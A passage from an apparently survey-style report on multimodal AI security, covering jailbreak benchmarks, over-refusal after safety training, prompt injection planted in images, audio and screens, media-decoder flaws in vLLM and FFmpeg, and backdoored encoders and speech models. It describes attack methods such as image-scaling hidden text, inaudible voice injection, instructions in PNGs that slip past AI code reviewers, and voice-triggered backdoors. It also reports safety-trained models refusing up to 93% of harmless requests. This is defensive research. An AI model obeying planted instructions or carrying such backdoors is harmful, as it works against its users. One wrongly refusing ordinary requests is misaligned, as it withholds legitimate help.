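Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MMJailBench*, tried to separate the ingredients of a jailbreak. They combined 272 harmful intents with 6 ways of framing the request, 5 kinds of relevant picture and 2 carriers, meaning that the instruction arrives either as ordinary text or as writing inside an image. That makes

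$$272 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16{,}320$$

test cases, which they ran on 16 models. GPT-5 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

Wang and colleagues identify framing as the most important factor. Success rates for the most and least successful framings of the same underlying request differed by more than 40 percentage points. Pictures mattered less, but one relevant to the request still raised the success rate by 8 to 13 points over no picture, while a blank, random or unrelated one raised it by at most 2.2 points. Earlier tests showed that a blank picture can shift a model's refusals, but most of the effect here came from the picture's content.

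In 14 of the 16 models, success rates varied more between harmful intents than between framings, so an average over many kinds of harm can hide a severe weakness in one of them. This doesn't show that intent matters more than framing, because the two ranges aren't directly comparable. The highest and lowest of 272 values will tend to lie further apart than the highest and lowest of 6. Chance also affects the rates for intents more, because each intent has only 60 test cases per model, compared with 2,720 for each framing.

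Written instructions succeeded more often as ordinary text (50.7%) than as writing inside an image (40.6%). To see whether the models had merely misread the images, the researchers recalculated the rates without misunderstood cases:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

*N* is the number of cases, *N*<sub>success</sub> the number of successful attacks and *N*<sub>mismatch</sub> the number of requests the model failed to understand. The rates became 50.9% and 42.3%, so misreading explains only a small part of the difference, whereas it explained most of the difference in Azulay and colleagues' pair D.

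The average again hides large differences between models. Changing the carrier moved the attack success rate by 50 points for LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 and by less than 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overall rates ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was judging its own answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a low rate, at 9%.

### Text attacks read aloud

*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether jailbreaks written for text still work as speech. It used five omni-models, which are trained to handle text, audio and other modalities in one system. A scoring model rated how harmful each response was, from 0 to 1.

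Plain harmful requests rarely led to harmful answers, scoring 0.04 in text and 0.05 in speech. But explicit refusals were less common in speech, where 26% of responses contained no recognized refusal phrase, compared with 10% in text. Three text jailbreaks averaged 0.71 to 0.87 in writing and 0.45 to 0.70 when a speech generator read them aloud. Four attacks designed for audio averaged 0.23 to 0.62. The written jailbreaks were therefore the strongest on average, and reading one aloud often worked as well as an attack designed for audio.

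Chen and colleagues explain the transfer with a mathematical bound:

$$\left|P_{\text{audio}} - P_{\text{text}}\right| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}}$$

The two *P*s are the probabilities of a harmful response to the spoken and written versions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the model represents the two versions internally, and is zero when the representations have the same distribution. With a divergence of 0.02, the probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. With a divergence of 2, the limit is 1, which is no restriction because two probabilities can never differ by more than that.

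On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the attack with a divergence of 0.02 scored 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech. Another, with a divergence of 3.33, scored 0.62 in text and 0.36 in speech. On InteractiveOmni, all three divergences exceeded 3, and every spoken attack scored less than half as much as its written version. These are harmfulness scores, not probabilities, so they illustrate the bound but don't strictly test it.

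The bound also applies to safe behaviour. Plain harmful requests could have similar internal representations in text and speech, and neither form led to much harmful content. Bringing the modalities closer together may therefore carry over a developer's safety training along with its flaws.

### A weak channel or an inherited weakness

The vulnerability looks more like a general weakness that comes from the language model and affects every channel than one specific to images. Image attacks succeeded more often than text attacks in fewer than half of Azulay and colleagues' comparisons, and in *MMJailBench* attacks written inside images succeeded less often than text attacks. Differences between models are also much larger than differences between channels. GPT-5.2 stayed below 25% in every column of the table above, while Qwen3-VL-32B never fell below 38%.

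But inheritance can't be the whole explanation, because then models should refuse plain requests equally often in any form. Zhang and colleagues found large drops in refusals when a picture was added, even in commercial models.

Whether the words of a request reach the language model intact may explain most of these results. Reading a request aloud or writing it legibly in an image preserves its words, and neither method was consistently better than ordinary text at producing harmful answers. When part of the meaning is in a picture or a tone of voice, the model has to infer that something is wrong, and the refusals it learned from text are less reliable. This explanation is an inference from studies that used different models, attacks and judges. It doesn't explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 did so badly on the images in pair A, since the text version also required the model to work out the request.

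The two weaknesses need different fixes. Better refusals in text should help in every channel, because every channel uses them. Risks that can be recognized only from an image or a voice need training examples that contain images and voices.

### The cost of multimodal safety training

Safety training can sharply reduce jailbreaks, but it often makes models refuse harmless requests too. In *Safe in Its Own Words*, Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained two open reasoning models with several sets of safety examples. They measured attack success on two collections of known jailbreaks, and wrong refusals on two collections of harmless requests that look or sound sensitive. One harmless request pairs a photograph of a basketball game with the words "Shoot!!" and asks whether they are safe. One of the trained models refused to answer.

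| Safety training | LLaVA-CoT: attacks succeed | LLaVA-CoT: wrong refusals | R1-Onevision: attacks succeed | R1-Onevision: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.1% | 30.7% | 60.3% | 33.4% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% | 0.2% | 85.2% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% | 1.3% | 69.5% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% | 6.1% | 62.0% |
| Yousaf and colleagues' method | 1.7% | 55.9% | 2.6% | 58.7% |

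VLGuard nearly eliminated the known attacks, but the model trained on it refused 93% of harmless borderline requests, so it did not reliably distinguish them from harmful ones. Ordinary ability tests can miss this damage. LLaVA-CoT's average score on five such tests only fell from 61.5% to 61.1% after Think-in-Safety training, even though its wrong refusals more than doubled.

Yousaf and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training on examples written by a different, often stronger model, because the trained model picks up that model's habits and refusal threshold. In their method, the model writes its own examples with guidance, first on the reasoning and then on the final answer. Attacks succeeded about as rarely as with Think-in-Safety, and the model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests, but its rate of wrong refusals was still about 25 points higher than before training. The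 harmless requests in the tests are deliberately difficult, so users would see far fewer wrong refusals in everyday use. The measured attack success rates may be too low, because the tests used fixed collections of attacks rather than adaptive ones.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to move harmful requests containing images past the refusal threshold that text training had already created. Four open models then refused 99% of harmful multimodal requests on average, with less than a 2% loss of general performance. This looks like a much better tradeoff, but Think-in-Safety shows that general performance can hold up while wrong refusals rise sharply.

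Strengthening the text-learned signal without training has its own side effects, which vary from model to model. The method of D'Incà and colleagues left Qwen3-VL's score on a test of university-level questions unchanged but lowered Qwen3.5's from 50.8% to 38.2%. A competing defence, which they had to train on multimodal data, made Gemma 3 refuse 71% of harmless images but Qwen3-VL only 2.5%. A developer can't assume that a defence's side effects will be as small on a new model as they were on the last one.

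One remedy for wrong refusals is to train the model on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, as *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does, so that it learns when not to refuse. For sound, even measuring wrong refusals is new. Earlier tests mostly converted written requests to speech, which leaves out cases where the surroundings change the meaning. *AOR-Bench* (2026) adds these cases by pairing alarming words with background sounds that make them harmless.

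## Instructions planted in images, audio, documents and screens

Someone who plants instructions in a receipt, a medical scan or a web page wants the model to work against its user. OWASP, a software security non-profit, has ranked prompt injection first in three successive lists of the main risks to applications built on language models.

OWASP (2026) published the latest list in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the list defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The 2026 edition counts images, audio and video as input. It also counts retrieved documents, tool results and stored memory, according to Eric (2026) in *多模態注入*, a Chinese-language security tutorial. The definition covers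 more than indirect injection, since it includes cases where a user's own clumsy wording causes the unintended behaviour.

### Why a model can obey a picture

The company's instructions, the employee's request and the restaurant's receipt all reach the language model in one sequence. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, write the probability of an answer *y* as

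$$P(y \mid x_p, x_v) = \prod_{i} P(y_i \mid y_{<i},\ x_p,\ x_v)$$

Here *x<sub>p</sub>* is the text prompt, *x<sub>v</sub>* is the image, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th token of the answer and *y*<sub><*i*</sub> is the answer so far. The model generates each token based on everything to the right of the bar. The formula has no term for who supplied the image or whether that person has authority over the model.

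Serving software marks where the operator's instructions end and the user's message begins, and developers train models to give the two different weight. But the photograph is normally part of the user's message, so the restaurant's words are labeled as the employee's. The markers are also just tokens, and although a model learns to respect them, nothing forces it to.

A blanket rule against following text in images would prevent many useful tasks. If someone photographs a form and asks for help filling it in, the model should follow the printed directions about date formats and block capitals. The model has to distinguish printed directions that serve the user's request from those that don't.

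### Readable text, overlooked text and no text

People use "image prompt injection" for several methods that have little in common technically. Eric separates them by what the image contains. Some images contain plain printed text that anyone can read. Others contain text so faint or tiny that a person could find it but probably won't. Another tutorial, Vivian's *AI 黑魔法（10）* (2026), recounts a 2023 demonstration in which the engineer Riley Goodside gave a model an image that looked blank, and the model produced an announcement of a sale at a cosmetics chain. Other images contain no readable text, only an adversarial perturbation or a message hidden in the file's data.

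Software that extracts text from pictures may find faint letters, but it cannot find a perturbation that contains none. Perturbations are harder to make than printed text, however, because they require computation and usually some knowledge of the target.

Yang and colleagues used perturbed images to get models to carry out a task of the attacker's choosing in 66% of cases, compared with an average of about 17% for four earlier methods. Their simulated attacker could not see inside the target model but was unusually well informed, because it knew the original picture and the exact words of the user's request. A restaurant that prints receipts would know neither, since the employee takes the photograph and the restaurant can only guess what the employee will type.

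Planted instructions can also fail when the text is readable. Eric added instructions to a synthetic event poster and asked Google's Gemma 4 to summarise it, with five runs for each of four versions: no instructions, clear instructions in the image, faint instructions in the image, and the same instructions as ordinary text. The model repeated a code printed on the poster in all 20 runs, so it could read the image, but it never obeyed the instructions. Because the text version failed too, the test doesn't show that images are safer than text. The sample was also very small. With only five runs per version, an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail every run about one time in 20.

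### What the person perceives and what the model receives

Some attacks rely on people overlooking text, while others rely on the person and the model having different versions of the same file. Vivian points out that each processing step can change the content, and gives several of the examples in this table.

| Input | What a person perceives | What the model may receive |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | The original picture | A smaller copy, in which text can appear that was not visible before |
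| PDF document | A page with fonts, colours and layers | Text extracted from the file, a picture of the page, or both |
| Picture from a company's archive | The picture | The picture plus its file name, description and camera data |
| Speech | The voice the person is listening to | All the sound the microphone picks up, or a transcript of it |
| Video | Continuous motion with sound | Selected frames, subtitles and text recognised on the screen |

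Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems* reports that researchers at the security company Trail of Bits, building on academic work from 2020, showed that instructions hidden in an image can become legible only after a system shrinks it. A careful employee could therefore study the original at full size and find nothing.

Text extraction from PDFs usually discards colour and position. A white sentence on a white page is invisible to a reader but looks like any other sentence once extracted. Similarly, a plain transcript of speech may not show that a second person was talking.

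Two products built on the same model can therefore have different weaknesses. One may send a scan straight to the vision encoder, while the other runs text recognition first and sends only the extracted text. OpenAI's models ignore file names and metadata, but a file name can still reach the model if the surrounding software copies it into the prompt. Vivian suggests asking whether users can see the version the model received, and which version the system trusts when the extracted text and the picture disagree.

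### When the harm is a wrong answer

A model with no tools can still do damage if somebody relies on its output. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images from 18 patients, all with confirmed cancers that were easy to see. Three images each came from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscopy. In 594 attacks on four models, the researchers planted an instruction to report a healthy organ, placing it in the text prompt, the image itself or the image before it.

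| Model | Lesions missed, no injection | Lesions missed, with injection | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is the miss rate without injection and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate with it, the share of correct detections lost is

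$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

assuming that an injection never helps a model find a lesion. Clusmann and colleagues instead define attack success as the simple difference between the two miss rates. This gives 67% for GPT-4o and 51% for Reka Core and makes Reka Core look sturdier. But Reka Core had already missed 41% of the lesions, so there were fewer left for an attack to hide. Measured against what each model could detect, the two were equally easy to mislead.

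For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny text did about as much harm as large, clear text. Faint text did less harm to the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of lesions with faint text and 58% with clear text. Claude 3 Opus missed only 14% with faint text, less than half its miss rate with no injection. The attack is unlikely to have made the model better at detecting lesions, so this result is a sign of how imprecise the rates become when 18 patients are split into subgroups.

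Clusmann and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first one's answer and look for malicious content in the image. This did not help GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Reka Core. A checker adds little protection when it reads the same planted text and has the same weaknesses as the model it checks.

Every patient in that study had cancer, so the researchers could only measure missed disease. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 surgical video clips and eight tasks, such as spotting a needle left in the patient. False text on the screen throughout the clip lowered accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 74% to 22% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text in a single early frame lowered accuracy less,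 to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

A caption denying bleeding cut Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 100% to 42% on ten clips where bleeding was visible, and a caption reporting bleeding cut its accuracy from 70% to 3% on ten clips without any. Text styled like the device information that operating-room screens normally show lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy from 80% to 50%, as much as a conspicuous caption did, though the other three models resisted it better.

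These captions were false statements rather than commands, which makes them harder to defend against. A model could in principle learn to refuse orders that appear in a picture, but it can't ignore every label on a surgical monitor, because most of them are true and useful. When the surgical researchers asked models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict, the planted text corrupted those assessments too. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the text disrupts perception, not just the final decision. That may be right, but the written reasoning would look the same if a model took its verdict from the caption and then wrote observations to match.

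Neither study involved a hospital's live systems or a doctor who might have noticed the error. An attacker would first have to alter the files on their way to the model. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that an attacker could do this through discs from outside imaging centres or malicious browser extensions.

### When the model can act

When a model can use tools, the same kind of failure produces an action, possibly before anyone has read an answer. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied voice assistants that hear a bystander's planted speech while the user is talking. Their test set has 2,160 attack recordings, covering 10 kinds of attack and 8 everyday scenarios. They gave 11 models simulated tools and counted an attack as successful when the record of responses and tool calls showed the model following the attacker.

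On average, 49% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate ranged from 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 69% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it varied much more by type of attack, from 6% to 82%. The average understates the danger because a real attacker would favor the methods that work.

Models that followed instructions well were generally easier to hijack. Without an attack, Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of users' requests and Flash-Lite 42%. Across the 11 models, this completion rate correlated with the attack success rate at about 0.79, or 0.63 without Flash-Lite. Liu and colleagues call this a capability paradox. But Qwen3-Omni-Flash had the highest completion rate, 93.5%, and a below-average attack success rate of 45%, so a model can evidently follow users' instructions well without being so easy to hijack.

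The models completed only 25% of users' own requests on average when under attack, down from 76%. A user who asks about the weather and gets no forecast may suspect a problem, but by then the assistant may already have acted on the planted instructions.

Liu and colleagues also tested a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers who did not know when an attack would come. Attacks designed to be inaudible succeeded about 60% of the time, and few participants noticed them. With some other attacks, people heard a voice but did not understand its purpose. In one demonstration, the phone sent the user's live location to the attacker while the user was asking for a weather report and a travel route. The volunteers were 20 to 40 years old and came from the researchers' own laboratory. Results could also differ on other devices.

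An attack can also pass a check and take effect later. In July 2026, the academic ASSET Research Group demonstrated this with software projects, where AI tools often review proposed changes before a developer accepts them. According to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images*, two such tools, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged a change that contained a plain-text instruction to leak the project's passwords and keys. When the researchers put the instructions in a PNG image, the change passed AI review. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that a coding agent followed the instructions during a later task.

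Comparing the plain-text and image versions is valuable because it shows that the reviewers could recognise the instruction when they read it. The reviewer and the agent were separate AI systems, so the project depended on the reviewer inspecting everything the agent might later open. The reports describe a proof of concept and give no success rate over repeated attempts.

Asking the user for permission is a common safeguard against these attacks, but it works only if the user gets the real question. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach found a way around this safeguard in Google's Gemini voice assistant on Android, using an ordinary message notification from an app such as WhatsApp or Slack. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* explains that Gemini's speech function did not read link text aloud, so the screen displayed the real approval question while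 the user heard a harmless one. A driver answering by voice would have had little reason to check the screen.

An attacker could have used the flaw to start a Zoom video call, operate smart-home devices and invent messages from the user's contacts, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications*. They could also have written to the assistant's long-term memory, so that the effects outlasted the conversation. SafeBreach told Google about the flaw in August 2025, and Google patched it in mid-November by improving its content classifiers. The details became public in June 2026.

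In this case the planted material was text, and the difference between what the human and the machine perceived arose when the system converted its reply to speech. A developer who checks only the model's inputs would miss this difference.

### An invoice and the right to pay

The expense assistant can only add a row to a database. Suppose the company also runs an agent that reads incoming invoices, looks up suppliers and sends payments. An attacker emails it an invoice as an image, with planted text meant to direct money to the attacker's account. For the money to move, all of the following has to go wrong:

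1. **Arrival.** The company accepts the invoice from a sender it has not verified, or the attacker has taken over a real supplier's email account.
2. **Conversion and checking.** The planted text survives resizing or text extraction, and any input filter misses it.
3. **Reading.** The model follows the text as an instruction, or believes it as a genuine change of bank details.
4. **Tool call.** The agent has the right to request a payment to an account the company has never used.
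5. **Payment software.** The software accepts the request without matching it to an order or to the supplier's recorded account, and the amount is below any limit.
6. **Approval.** The company requires no human approval, or the approver doesn't notice that anything is wrong.
7. **Discovery.** Nobody spots the payment while the bank can still recall it.

Only the third step is a failure of the model. The chance of a loss is the product of the chances of failure at each step, given that all the earlier steps have already failed:

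$$P(\text{loss}) = \prod_{k=1}^{7} P(F_k \mid F_1, \ldots, F_{k-1})$$

where *F<sub>k</sub>* is a failure at step *k*. The condition after the bar is easy to overlook. Imagine that 45 of 1,000 hostile invoices get as far as the approver. If the approver compares each invoice with the supplier's record and misses one problem in ten, four or five get through. If the approver sees only a summary written by the agent, the summary will probably repeat whatever the planted text said. An approver who then passes nine in ten lets about 40 through. These numbers are invented, but they show why seven safeguards are worth much less when one failure can cause the next.

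Steps 1, 5, 6 and 7 of this invoice fraud would be much the same if a person handled the company's payments. But a deceived clerk would only pay the false invoice, while an agent that follows instructions planted in it might also alter another supplier's details or report a check that it never made.

If the agent could only read and summarise, the same failure at step 3 would produce a misleading summary but no payment. OWASP calls the wider problem excessive agency, meaning that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. It moved the problem from sixth to third place in its 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's main advice on injection is to assume when designing the system that the model will eventually be fooled, and to limit what it can do when that happens.

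### Attacks seen in use

The medical, surgical, audio and coding cases are all demonstrations by researchers, and so is the Gemini case, although it involved a product in public use. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), describes a flaw that researchers discovered and Google has patched, with no victims, despite the word "exploited" in its title. The injection rates that developers publish also come from tests.

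OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for its 2026 list, and 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Invicti. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. It came first because a vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter.

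OWASP says few successful injection attacks reach a public database because companies work hard to stop them. That is plausible for text, but if injection through images, audio and video is "mostly undefended", as Invicti describes it, strong defences can't be the reason that few of those attacks are on record. Attackers may not be using them much yet, perhaps because planting text is easier, or victims may mistake the attacks for the model's ordinary misreadings.

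There is some evidence of indirect injection outside the laboratory. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, documented 22 techniques in March 2026, according to a secondhand account by SoftwareSeni. That count doesn't separate media from text or show how many attacks took place or succeeded. Calculating an attack rate would also require an estimate of how many systems were exposed. There is strong published evidence that instructions in images and sound can work, but very little on how often they have harmed anyone outside a laboratory.

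## Flaws in media software, training data and reused model parts

Planted instructions work only if the model follows them, but some attacks don't depend on that, so better refusals don't help against them. An attacker can use a malformed file to take over a server while the software is still unpacking it. Someone with access to a model's training can build in hidden behaviour months before anyone uses the model.

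### Why media decoders keep failing

A compressed picture or video file includes the picture's dimensions, which the decoder uses to work out how much memory to reserve. If parts of the file are inconsistent and the decoder doesn't check for this, it may write more data than the reserved space (the buffer) can hold and overwrite adjacent memory. Often the program just crashes, but in the worst case the attacker controls what the decoder writes there and uses it to run code on the machine. Most decoders are C programs, and C is fast but doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of a buffer.

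Such errors can last for decades. In June 2026, an AI agent found 21 unknown flaws in FFmpeg, a free library that decodes video and sound in browsers, phones and streaming services. The oldest dates from 2003, and several others had been there for 15 to 20 years, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*. Formal audits and millions of hours of fuzzing, in which a program feeds the decoder malformed files to see whether it breaks, had missed them. Another FFmpeg flaw went unnoticed for 16 years although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to a news story that the forum user nicolaasjan reposted in *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic's Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*. Tests can run a faulty line many times without exposing the flaw if the line fails only for a rare combination of values.

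A server for a text-only model doesn't need these decoders. When a server accepts pictures or video, anyone who can send it a request chooses what the decoder opens, often on the same machine that handles other users' requests. Ferris (2026) argues in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that the designers of serving programs such as vLLM originally assumed trusted callers, mostly researchers running models on their own machines. Companies now use the same software for public services.

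### Two flaws that add up to a takeover

In February 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-22778. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates it 9.8 out of 10 for severity because an attacker without a login could take complete control of the server. According to the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, it affects vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

The attack combines two weaknesses. One is that when vLLM received an invalid image, its error message revealed a memory address. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so that an attacker who can corrupt memory doesn't know which address to target. The NVD estimates that the leak cut the number of guesses needed from 4 billion to about 8.

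The other weakness is a buffer overflow in an FFmpeg image decoder, which NVD's *CVE-2025-9951* lists with a severity of 7.2. The two scores come from different versions of the rating scale, so they can't be compared exactly. Still, a company that installs updates in order of severity might have put off updating the decoder. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue, is dated 9 September 2025, almost five months before the vLLM disclosure.

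GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) states that the takeover works only where vLLM serves a video model, so a company whose expense assistant reads only photographs would have been safe from it. GitLab also reports that a default installation requires no login and that turning on vLLM's access key did not prevent the attack. vLLM's operator guidance, *Security*, warns against relying on that key alone because it protects only some of the server's functions.

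Red Hat builds vLLM into several commercial products. It found no workaround that met its standards, so the remedy was to update. Updates take time to reach everyone who reuses a component. The NVD's change history shows that Red Hat added links to three security notices on 29 June 2026, nearly five months after vLLM's own fix.

### Typed placeholders, fetched files and exhausted memory

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) describes a flaw in which vLLM treated text typed by a user as the placeholder tokens that mark where a picture or video goes. It then looked for a picture that didn't exist, and the process serving the model could crash. An attacker could exploit the multimodal code without sending any media. The flaw affects versions from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0. Red Hat's tracker marks it as high priority, while *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity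 institute, rates it medium, at 6.5. Prompt injection also exploits a confusion between data and instructions, but this confusion was in ordinary code, which programmers can correct outright.

vLLM has repeatedly had flaws in how it fetches media from web addresses. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6242* (2025) describes how it fetched files from addresses supplied by users without adequately restricting where they led. An outsider could use the server to contact systems on a company's internal network that were otherwise out of reach. By January 2026 vLLM had a restriction, but NVD's *CVE-2026-24779* explains that two parts of the program interpreted the same address differently, so the server could approve one destination and contact another. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-73560* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reported that the code for one model did not apply the restrictions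 at all and could also read files stored on the server.

Serving programs support many models, and each model may need its own code to prepare images and sound. That code can undo protections that work everywhere else. Ferris describes a case from October 2026 in which the image processor for NVIDIA's Nemotron-VL model changed a size limit for the whole program and let a caller exhaust the server's memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22773* (2026) records a flaw in another model's code that let a single image stop the server.

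Media can exhaust memory because decoding expands a file enormously. With three bytes per pixel, a video of *n* frames, each *w* pixels wide and *h* high, takes up

$$M = 3 \times w \times h \times n$$

bytes once decoded. A single 1920 × 1080 frame needs about 6.2 million bytes. One minute of video at 30 frames per second needs 11.2 billion if the software decodes every frame and keeps them all in memory, although the compressed file may hold only a few million. A limit on file size therefore doesn't limit memory use.

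vLLM lacked some of the necessary limits and applied another too late. NVD's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) concerns requests with no cap on the number of video frames, and Enginsight's *CVE-2026-37237* (2026) concerns remote files of unlimited size. For audio uploads there was a limit, 25 MB by default, but according to NVD's *CVE-2026-55646* the server read the whole file into memory before checking it. These flaws make a service unavailable and don't by themselves expose data. Ferris notes that an outage is costlier here than on an ordinary web server, because the machines are expensive and often can't resume interrupted work.

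All of these advisories describe what an attacker could do, not how many attacks have taken place.

### Limiting what a bad file can do

Patching removes a known flaw only if the patch addresses the cause. vLLM can also accept image vectors that the caller has already computed, and malformed vectors could crash the server or possibly corrupt its memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), an earlier fix had only switched this feature off by default, so operators who switched it back on were still exposed. Patching can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, and the FFmpeg discoveries suggest that many remain.

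Running the decoder in a separate process with no passwords, no network access and a fixed amount of memory limits the damage from unknown flaws. The decoder receives a file and returns pixels. An attacker who takes it over can still return a false picture, but can't reach the model or the company's network without a second flaw to break out of the isolation. Web browsers have long confined risky code in this way. Copying the pixels from one process to another takes extra processing, which becomes significant for video. vLLM's guidance recommends isolated networks and minimal access rights for the server, but doesn't cover isolating the decoder.

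Operators can also accept fewer formats. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RXSADDFE · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* reports a memory error in the FFmpeg decoder for a GoToMeeting video format. The expense assistant doesn't need to read meeting recordings, so its operator could disable that decoder without affecting users. The server has to identify the format from the file's contents, because anyone can rename a file. It should also limit dimensions, length and number of frames as well as bytes, and enforce those limits before the software decodes the file. Tools that clean valid files usually have to decode them first, so they need the same protection.

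The simplest defence against abuse of web addresses is to refuse them and require an upload. If a product needs remote files, vLLM lets operators list the permitted domains and block redirects, which could otherwise lead from a permitted site to a forbidden one. Operators have to set both options themselves. NVIDIA's *Multimodal Model Serving* describes stricter defaults in Dynamo, a serving layer that can run on top of vLLM. Dynamo blocks internal addresses and rechecks every redirect unless the operator loosens the rules.

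None of these measures stops text planted in a valid photograph, because the decoder reproduces the text accurately. They also don't help if the model was already compromised when the company installed it.

### Poisoned data and backdoored encoders

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces backdoors in neural networks to 2013 and gives the standard example of a classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when a particular sticker is on it. Without the sticker, the classifier works normally.

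An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Companies collect much of that data from the web, where outsiders control the content, and Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical. An attacker who works for a model supplier, or has broken into its systems, has more options because they can train the model directly and then publish or deliver it.

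A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, which Krčo and colleagues cite, found that attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, regardless of dataset size. This finding concerns text. In a hypothetical case where 500 poisoned examples were enough, they would make up 5% of a dataset of 10,000 examples but only 0.0005% of one with 100 million. Someone who inspected a random sample of the larger dataset would almost certainly see none of them.

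Audio backdoors can use triggers that people don't notice. In *Modulation-Based Backdoors* (2026), Cai, Zhang and colleagues attacked speaker recognition systems using changes in sound that listeners often can't perceive. The attacks worked both with digital files and with sound in a physical setting, and they resisted several current backdoor defences. A backdoor that Bartolini and colleagues planted in OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper in 2024 was easier to stop. Its trigger was environmental sound rather than speech, so software that detects whether anyone is speaking could counter it.

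There is less research on attacks during the training of multimodal models than on attacks against finished systems. Jain and colleagues tabulate 65 studies, of which 11 concern attacks during training.

A backdoored encoder is a particular problem for the companies that reuse it. Such an encoder might normally turn a picture of a receipt into vectors for a receipt, but produce vectors for something else when a trigger is present. The language model receives only the vectors, not the original pixels, so it can't detect the change, and safety training on the language model doesn't repair the encoder. Many developers attach an existing encoder and leave it largely unchanged to avoid the cost of training one, so a single tampered file could end up in dozens of products whose makers have never dealt with the attacker. CLIP is reused widely enough to show how far such a file could spread, though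 nothing suggests that CLIP itself has a backdoor.

### A backdoor that responds to one person's voice

Most audio backdoors require the attacker to get the trigger into the recording, for example by playing a sound near the microphone. In experiments published in October 2026, Krčo and colleagues instead used a chosen person's natural voice as the trigger. The attacker needs access to the model's training and some public recordings of that person, but no access to anything the person says later.

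In the main test, the compromised models were supposed to replace whatever the actor Judi Dench said with a fixed phrase and transcribe everybody else correctly. The researchers tested them on real recordings from sessions left out of training. The table compares the attack's success with the models' ordinary transcription quality, measured by word error rate on LibriSpeech (audiobook readings) and FLEURS, another speech test.

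| Model | Phrase appears for the target | Phrase appears for other speakers | LibriSpeech errors, before → after | FLEURS errors, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 3.5% → 4.2% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% → 3.1% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% → 3.9% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 5.8% → 1.9% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

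The larger Qwen model made fewer mistakes on LibriSpeech after the attack than before, probably because the attackers had trained it on other recordings from the same collection. On FLEURS, however, the larger model produced the planted phrase for 19% of ordinary recordings, and the smaller Qwen model for 26%. A buyer who tested only on LibriSpeech might therefore prefer the compromised model, although a test on FLEURS would immediately reveal the problem.

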